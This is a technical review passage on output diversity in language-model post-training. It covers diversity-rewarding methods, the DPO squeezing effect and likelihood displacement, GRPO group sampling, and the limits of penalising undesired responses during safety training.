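To match the variety in a population, developers can train a model on that population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this in their survey experiments. After training on about 3,000 answers spread over many questions, the chance that two of a model's answers matched was typically within 10 per cent of the chance for two people. This held for all four models on all three surveys. The programs that models wrote also moved closer to the human level of variety, whether they had started out too similar or too different.

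There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let C be the chance that two answers match, p the distribution of human answers and q the model's distribution. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If training brings the KL divergence down to 0.01, the chance that two of the model's answers agree can differ by at most 0.1 from the chance that two people agree. If two people agree 25 per cent of the time, two of the model's answers must agree between 15 and 35 per cent of the time. The model's effective number of answers, calculated as one divided by the sum of squared shares, is then between 2.9 and 6.7, compared with 4 for people. A model could match people on this measure and still give different answers, so developers also need to check which answers it gives.

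Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that adding ordinary instruction-tuning examples made a model's stories less varied. This is compatible with the survey finding, because in both cases the model moved towards the variety of its training examples. Survey answers from thousands of people are varied, while instruction-tuning examples are much narrower than the web text that base models learn from. In a controlled test on about 200,000 simple stories, Springer and colleagues limited the training data to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the model's range of topics narrowed with the data.

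Their remedy is to separate the choice of what to write about from the way of writing it. It begins in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and main characters, and the base model learns to write the tags before the text. Instruction tuning also includes tags, but training ignores the model's errors on them, so it learns how to write a good response without learning the examples' narrow choice of subjects. When someone uses the finished model, it first generates tags and then a response that fits them:

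P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and z the tags. R comes mainly from pretraining and Q from instruction tuning.

Springer and colleagues tested this on stories that began "Once upon a time". A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location and genre, and the table gives the average entropy of the labels.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with tags | Lost diversity recovered |
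|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of ordinary tuning. But the method only works for developers who can train a model from the beginning, since adding tags during instruction tuning alone helped little. The models were also very small by current standards. One of the more original stories, about a soaring crime rate and an "alarming decline in the medical field", barely made sense.

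### When the pool contains only one idea

DivPO and MoDA reward the most unusual responses in a pool. If every response in the pool expresses the same idea, the reward favours an unusual wording of that idea. Among the newer models' single-metaphor responses about time, 85.1 per cent used a river, so a pool of six such responses would contain only rivers about 38 per cent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt for their word lists, and a pool of that size would almost certainly include another metaphor. However, any particular metaphor with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each response would still be absent from about 37 per cent of such pools.

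DivPO can favour the wrong response even when the pool contains two ideas. In the earlier example, one idea had 90 wordings at 1 per cent each and a second had a single wording at 10 per cent. If DivPO measures rarity by probability, it will treat the first idea's wordings as rarer and make that idea even more common. Grouping responses by meaning first would avoid this, as it would for inverse probability scaling, but DivPO doesn't do this.

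No experiment has measured how often these problems arise, but some published examples suggest that they do. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's sixteen lists included "witness" eleven times. DivPO produced 58 different words, compared with DPO's 31, but many of them concerned prophecy or mystery, including "prophecy", "prophetic", "omens", "enigmatic" and "mystical". Of DivPO's first four stories called "The City of Lost Sounds", two began with the air alive with faint sounds, and two featured a murmuration of starlings.

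Schaeffer and colleagues found that embeddings, which MoDA compares, are also an unreliable measure of whether ideas differ. Because MoDA's training rewards embedding distance, tests that use embeddings are especially likely to overstate the gain in diversity.

The best evidence that MoDA produces new ideas is that it named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, while the original model named about 18. The results were less encouraging when the models were asked for a book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but these included four with similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Training seems to have replaced one attractor with another, and some of these books fit the question less well than *To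 Kill a Mockingbird*.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, a method that scores diversity with a trained model and multiplies that score by quality. The model could in principle learn to ignore differences in wording. But in tests by MoDA's developers, Darling increased diversity much less than MoDA did, and one of Darling's two versions lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

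A small pool matters less if training repeatedly samples from the updated model. A rare idea that is rewarded once becomes more likely to appear in later pools, where it can be rewarded again. DivPO's score on the persona task was 54.1 per cent when the pairs came from the current model and 45.0 per cent when they all came from the original one. This difference is consistent with rare ideas becoming more common through repeated rewards, but does not prove it.

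### Rare answers can be harmful

A model's rare answers can include both original ideas and harmful mistakes, and a reward for rarity encourages both. Suppose that 30 responses pass DivPO's quality threshold. Twenty-seven give the same safe answer, two give original and useful ones, and one is harmful but the reward model overrated it. A random choice would pick the harmful response about 3 per cent of the time. If the three unusual responses are equally rare, DivPO will pick it a third of the time. Selecting for rarity therefore makes the reward model's errors on unusual responses much more harmful.

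Soft Preference Learning carries a similar risk, because it raises the probability of unlikely responses in general. If ordinary training gives a harmful response a probability of 0.1 per cent and one safe alternative 99.9 per cent, setting α to twice β raises the harmful response's probability to 3.1 per cent. The tagging method preserves a base model's range of subjects, which may include subjects that developers wanted to remove.

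These are arguments rather than findings. The tests of DivPO and MoDA did not count harmful responses, and *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions more varied unsafe output only as a risk. The closest evidence is the experiment in which rewarding diversity alone cut accuracy to 10.7 per cent. The gate prevented that, but wrong answers to benchmark questions are easier to detect than subtly harmful advice. A proper test would sample thousands of responses to each of the same harmful and borderline requests before and after diversity training, since any added harm could be rare.

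### Choosing the number of modes

MoDA trains with six roles for every prompt, a number that suited the researchers' hardware. In principle, six roles could push a model to invent wrong answers when a question has only one right answer, and could be too few to cover a question that has hundreds.

Neither problem appears severe. On benchmark questions, which mostly have one right answer, accuracy was 71.6 per cent with the roles and 73.2 per cent without them. The number of roles doesn't limit the number of answers, because each role can give different answers when sampled repeatedly, as the 40 shades of blue show. Training with a single role achieved about 86 per cent of the six-role version's gain in diversity, so most of the gain came from the reward rather than the numbering. The researchers did not try other numbers of roles, or check whether six works as well for prompts with three good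 answers as for prompts with three hundred.

### Varied prompts for safety training

Concentration can also make model-written training data repetitive. A model asked for thousands of harmful requests for safety training may write a few of them repeatedly. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, instead started with 2,500 existing harmful prompts and had a language model replace the harmful words with labelled slots, such as one for an illicit substance. The model then translated these templates into as many as 43 other languages, wrote two paraphrases of each, and filled the slots with different examples. Each original prompt could yield up to 15 harmful variants per language. Filling the slots with harmless examples produced matching requests that a model should answer.

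The fills showed little repetition. The harmful slots received more than 2.8 million different entries, about 70 per cent of total fills. No entry made up more than 1 per cent of any language's harmful fills, and variety didn't differ significantly between widely used languages and those with little training data. The harmless fills were even more varied, at 94 per cent. Repetition occurred mainly where few well-known examples exist, as with software vulnerabilities, and in a separate set of local references drawn from a fixed list for each language.

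These figures measure the variety of the slot fills, not of the requests. Every variant of a prompt keeps its original intent, so the dataset has at most 2,500 distinct requests, however many substances or weapons appear in it. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that adding more paraphrases and fills brought diminishing gains.

Changing the fills still exposes weaknesses. Many templates that drew an unsafe answer did so with only some of their fills. Testing each template with a single fill missed roughly half of the templates that could cause a failure. Local references and generic fills caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they elicited appeared with both.

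Training on the data made several models safer. For Apertus-8B, the share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 10.3 to 3.0 per cent after supervised tuning, and to 1.4 per cent after DPO. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 21.5 to 2.9 per cent after both stages, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent. Safety also improved in languages that were not in the training data.

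The main experiments compare models with and without this training, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety. One could measure this by training one copy of a model on 15 variants of each request and another on 15 copies of the original, then testing both on new requests. Varying the example answers separately would also help, because varied prompts that all receive the same refusal could still teach a model to refuse too much.

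## What happens when undesired responses are penalised

Developers who want to remove a behaviour often sample responses, mark the bad ones, and train the model to make them less likely. This fails if the behaviour never appears in the sample. It can also fail when the behaviour does appear, because penalising one response doesn't control which other responses become more likely.

### What a group of eight contains

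Reinforcement learning usually draws a small group of responses to each prompt, often eight. If a behaviour has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each response, about 34 per cent of groups of eight will contain it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 can cut that chance from 5 per cent to 0.28 per cent, and then only about 2 per cent of groups will contain the behaviour.

Large batches help if many prompts can produce the behaviour. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts per batch. If every prompt produced the behaviour in 5 per cent of responses, a batch would contain about 410 examples. At 0.28 per cent, it would contain about 23. If only one prompt can produce the behaviour, the other 1,023 add no examples.

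GRPO, which scores each response against its group's average, also needs a group to contain both good and bad responses. A response's advantage is its difference from that average divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 66 per cent of groups when a behaviour appears in 5 per cent of responses, because none of the eight shows it, and in the same share when it appears in 95 per cent, because all eight do. GRPO therefore does not penalise harmful responses when all eight in a group are harmful.

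Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, write the GRPO objective with the standard deviation of the group's rewards as a factor. If good responses get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, that factor is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 if one response in eight is bad, and zero if all eight get the same reward. In the one-in-eight case, the bad response has an advantage of −2.65 and each good one has 0.38. If six of the seven good responses give the model's most common answer, that answer gets most of the positive advantage.

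### Where the probability goes

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. Because the probabilities add up to one, pushing one response down must raise at least one other. A step that lowers the log-probability of response y changes the logits as follows, where η is the step size:

z_y → z_y − η(1 − p_y)

zᵢ → zᵢ + ηpᵢ, for every other response i

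Each other response's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely response gets the largest increase. With η at 1, a step against C changes the three logits by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.41, 0.32 and 0.02, and dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities. The effective number in the table uses Shannon entropy.

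| Step | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Against C | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Against B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Against A | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 2.3 |

The step against C reduced B's probability by more than a quarter, even though it penalised only C. Deleting C and rescaling the rest would have raised B's probability to 0.26. The same step against A makes both B and C more likely.

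For small steps, the formulas lead to a simple rule. When training penalises response y, another response i gains probability only if

pᵢ + p_y > Σ pⱼ²

The right-hand side is the sum of squared shares, which is high when the output is concentrated. Here it is 0.555, more than the combined 0.30 share of B and C, so B loses probability when training penalises C. Penalties on rare responses therefore suppress unpenalised responses most in models whose output is already concentrated.

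This describes single steps and may not describe where training ends. At the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective, two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so B would end up near 0.26. Training that stops early or uses a weak KL penalty may never reach that optimum.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this shift towards the most likely response the squeezing effect. They analysed a softmax classifier with fixed features and one penalised label. The penalised label always loses probability, and the most likely of the other labels always gains. If all the labels start equally likely, the others gain equally. If one label already has nearly all the probability, every label except that one loses. The effect gets stronger as the penalised label gets less likely.

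They then looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. During training they tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these, even the preferred responses, eventually became less likely.

To find where the probability had gone, the researchers looked up the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. Supervised tuning had raised the log-probability of the responses it trained on by less, from −130 to −90. The top tokens don't form a text the model would write, because each was predicted from the preceding words of the preferred response. But their rise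 in probability means the model was becoming more certain of choices it already favoured.

DPO often uses responses written by people or other models, and these may have very low probability under the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. DPO weakens its updates once the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one, but the study finds that this is often not enough.

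Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47 per cent of comparisons with a model trained the usual way before DPO, and 69 per cent after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. The remedy may be acceptable when the rejected response is the weaker of two decent answers, but when the rejected response is harmful, the first step trains the model to produce it.

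### When the preferred response also loses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the likelihood of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can succeed while both become less likely. This is harmless if the lost probability moves to responses that mean the same as the preferred one, but it can also move to responses that mean the opposite.

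An experiment showed this with one prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but mostly in favour of variants such as lower-case "yes".

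Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each token has its own list. A token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. If those two lists are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including much of what makes both words negative.

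Suppose each list has two numbers, which roughly measure negativity and emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, of "Never" by −1.24 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

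For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score, CHES, that predicts which preference pairs will cause displacement:

CHES = (Σh⁺) · (Σh⁻) − |Σh⁺|²

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states at each token of the preferred and the rejected response. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and on one standard dataset, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

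#### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals. If both or neither refused, they used a reward model to choose the preferred response. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests, from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training.

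Concentration helps to explain this result. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of requests. In those cases, training penalised the slightly worse refusal. Sampling responses from the model itself should make squeezing less severe, but it did not prevent the failure.

Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals and made them more common than before training. Adding an ordinary supervised term for the preferred response also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always causes such failures, and developers have used it successfully on many models.

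#### Does squeezing explain displacement?

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement, because Ren and Sutherland's simple analysis covers only the push down on the rejected response, while DPO also pushes the preferred one up. If both are candidates for the same next token and training adjusts the logits directly, the two pushes cancel out on every other logit, so the step only adds η to the preferred response's logit and subtracts η from the rejected one's.

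In the three-response example, a unit step that prefers B to C gives probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C. The penalty on C no longer lowers B's probability, and A's probability falls instead of rising. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response can never lose probability in this setting. An explanation of why it does in practice has to include the changes in the hidden states.

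Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in the same context. But the preferred and rejected responses usually diverge after a few words, and from then on each penalised token follows text that the preferred response doesn't contain. They argue that squeezing still dominates in those contexts. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

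### Two remedies from 2026

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the penalty once the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO objective by a gate:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.10)))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. When s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99, so the penalty is almost unchanged. The gate falls to 0.50 when s is 0.10 and to 0.08 when s is 0.05. Another version bases the gate on the response's least likely tokens.

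The table gives the average changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on a standard preference dataset. A change of −1 means a response becomes about 2.7 times less likely.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised tuning on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
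| Gated DPO, average token | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The gate kept the preferred responses, and most of the unrelated ones, from losing probability. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that aims for a fixed reward and so discourages an ever-growing gap, did nearly as well on the preferred responses. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here.

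Preferred responses gained in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In some of these, ordinary DPO had not caused severe squeezing, so there was little to fix. With LLaMA-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses by only 0.06 on one dataset and raised them by 1.13 on the other. AI judges favoured the gated models in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, too few to establish a small advantage.

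The log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 7.3 with the gate and by 26.4 under DPO without the gate, so the gated model remains far more likely to produce them. This is harmless when the responses are only clumsily worded, but it may matter when they contain dangerous instructions. Mouiche and Bahi did not test whether gating makes models less safe.

The gate can also miss the rare behaviours that developers most want to remove, because it detects unlikely text and a rare behaviour can consist mostly of predictable text. Suppose one token with a probability of 0.05 commits the model to a harmful answer, and each of the next 99 tokens has a probability of 0.8. The geometric mean is 0.78, and the tenth percentile, which the other version uses, is 0.8. Both gates stay open, although the deciding token was rare.

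#### Rehearsing unlikely answers

Huo and colleagues believe that squeezing also limits what GRPO can discover. Their method, SPS, alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model to imitate some of its own earlier responses. They keep three of every eight responses, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability, and train on them with a learning rate a thousand times lower than in the GRPO stage.

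They tested SPS on five sets of 30 competition mathematics problems and measured Pass@128, the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts. In the best-known result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 per cent with SPS and 53.3 per cent with GRPO alone, a difference of three problems.

In 30 comparisons with GRPO, SPS won 16, tied 8 and lost 6. All six losses were with the 7-billion-parameter model, as were six of the wins; the other ten wins were with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average accuracy per attempt was also lower with SPS in some cases. On one test it was 8.9 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent with GRPO.

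The results give only indirect evidence of squeezing. Sinha and colleagues showed that rewards alone can concentrate a model on whichever correct answer is already most common, and imitating rare responses would counteract that too. SPS is also poorly suited to removing bad behaviour. It adds correct answers to the imitation stage only when there are too few wrong ones, so it trains the model to imitate many answers that GRPO has just penalised.

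### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues found that models trained only on penalties still gave varied answers, whereas we would expect very repetitive ones if penalties push probability towards the most likely answer. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems in three ways, using only the correct responses, only the wrong ones, or both.

Penalising wrong answers without rewarding correct ones kept the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's output close to the base model's, while only rewarding correct answers reduced it sharply. With one attempt per problem, the model trained only with penalties was about as accurate as the others. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat the base model and generally did better than models trained with standard methods. The model trained only with rewards was less accurate than the base model when given more than eight attempts. For Qwen3-4B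 on one benchmark, training only with penalties gave an accuracy of 94.0 per cent with one attempt and 98.0 per cent with 64, almost the same as GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern as in the three-response example, with every other token's logit rising in proportion to its probability. They see this as a strength because probability moves to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. The update can widen or narrow the output, depending on which token it penalises. In the example, a step against A raises the effective number of responses from 2.1 to 2.3, and a step against C lowers it from 2.1 to 1.7.

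This experiment sampled responses from the model itself, so it penalised common mistakes more often than rare ones. A mistake with a 70 per cent probability appears 14 times as often as one with a 5 per cent probability. In DPO on a fixed dataset, by contrast, many of the rejected responses are ones the model would hardly ever produce.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this explanation more directly. They changed the weight of the most likely fifth and the least likely fifth of tokens in correct and incorrect responses. Stronger penalties on likely tokens in incorrect responses raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely ones lowered it. Rewarding unlikely tokens in correct responses also raised entropy, in line with the methods that reward rare, good answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*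 (2025) proposes a score for each token, meant to identify harmful GRPO updates before they happen.

Small samples may be another reason why training on mistakes preserves variety. In theory, raising the total probability of correct answers is the same goal as lowering that of wrong ones, because the two add up to one. The difference between the two methods must therefore come from how training carries them out, and small samples are a likely cause. If the model samples eight responses to a problem and all are correct, training on correct answers makes those eight more likely at the expense of correct answers that didn't appear, while training on mistakes leaves the model unchanged because there are none to penalise.

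The benefit doesn't extend to every model. Tang and colleagues found that training only on mistakes matched a standard method's Pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but harmed a model that DeepSeek had already tuned for reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Repeatedly lowering the probability of likely tokens can make irrelevant tokens more likely, as well as good alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when trained on both correct and wrong responses, with the correct ones given half as much weight.

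All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where software can check the answer. The higher entropy may reflect new wording rather than new ideas.

### Penalising a few named clusters

Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect for a simple classifier and observed changes consistent with it in small language models. Razin and colleagues showed that preference training can make refusals rarer, and Tang and colleagues showed that a penalty's effect on entropy depends on how likely the penalised token was. None of these experiments tested a natural plan for removing bad behaviour, which is to sample responses to a prompt, group them by meaning, have someone label each group, and penalise the bad ones.

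Applying these findings to clusters is an inference. The calculations below treat each cluster as a single response with its own logit and take a single step of size one. In a real model, clusters share words and weights, so penalising one can also lower the probability of its neighbours. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, for example, rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although training included neither.

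The plan should work best when there are a few distinct clusters and the sample contains all of them. Suppose two good clusters have 45 and 35 per cent of the responses and a bad one has 20 per cent. Thirty samples will almost certainly include all three. A training step that penalises the bad cluster cuts it to 7 per cent and raises the others to 55 and 38 per cent. The developer has already seen the kinds of responses that replace the bad ones.

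#### One good answer dominates

When one answer dominates, penalising a less common one can make the dominant answer even more common. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' responses that used a single metaphor for time, 85.1 per cent used the river, 5.2 per cent the pickpocket and 3.9 per cent the weaver. If a developer objected to the pickpocket, a training step penalising it would cut its share to about 1 per cent. It would also halve the weaver's share to 1.9 per cent and raise the river's to 94 per cent.

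This result is acceptable if the developer only wants to remove the behaviour and the dominant answer is good, but it is poor if the developer also wants variety. Pairing the penalty with a reward would avoid the problem in this simple model. A training step that rewards the weaver and penalises the pickpocket raises the weaver's probability to about 10 per cent and lowers the river's slightly, to 82 per cent. But the developer can do this only if a weaver appears in the sample, and a sample of eight responses would contain none 73 per cent of the time.

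#### The bad behaviour is scattered through the tail

Suppose 15 per cent of responses are bad, but they take 30 forms, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Fifty samples will contain about seven or eight bad responses, covering only six or seven of the 30 forms. A developer who penalises those forms leaves more than three quarters of the 30 untouched, unless the model generalises from the ones it saw. The penalties also fall on very rare responses, where squeezing is strongest.

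The bad responses share a fault but differ in meaning, so clustering is the wrong tool here. A judge that detects the fault can penalise it in any form that appears, including forms nobody has named. Over many batches, most of the forms would appear in training. However, with GRPO in groups of eight, the 27 per cent of groups with no bad response would provide no training signal, and any harmful form too rare to appear would remain.

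#### The dominant answer is the fault

When the most common response is the undesired one, the sample will contain it, and penalising it makes the output more varied at first, but the gain may not last. In the three-response example, one step against A lowers its probability from 70 to 58 per cent and raises the probabilities of B and C. After four steps, B has become the new attractor with 92 per cent, while A has about 5 per cent and C has 3 per cent, less than it started with. Sampling A in proportion to its probability would slow this process but lead to the same result.

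The outcome therefore depends on whether B is good, and a small sample may not have included B. If A starts at 95 per cent, two thirds of groups of eight contain only A, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. DPO can still form a pair from two bad responses, but this can make the outcome worse. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, refusals became even rarer.

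A developer in this position needs a good answer from somewhere else, such as a different prompt, another model or a person. In the refusal experiments, training on human-labelled responses from a range of models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. After any such training, the developer should draw new samples and cluster them again, because the old clusters don't show what has replaced the penalised answer.
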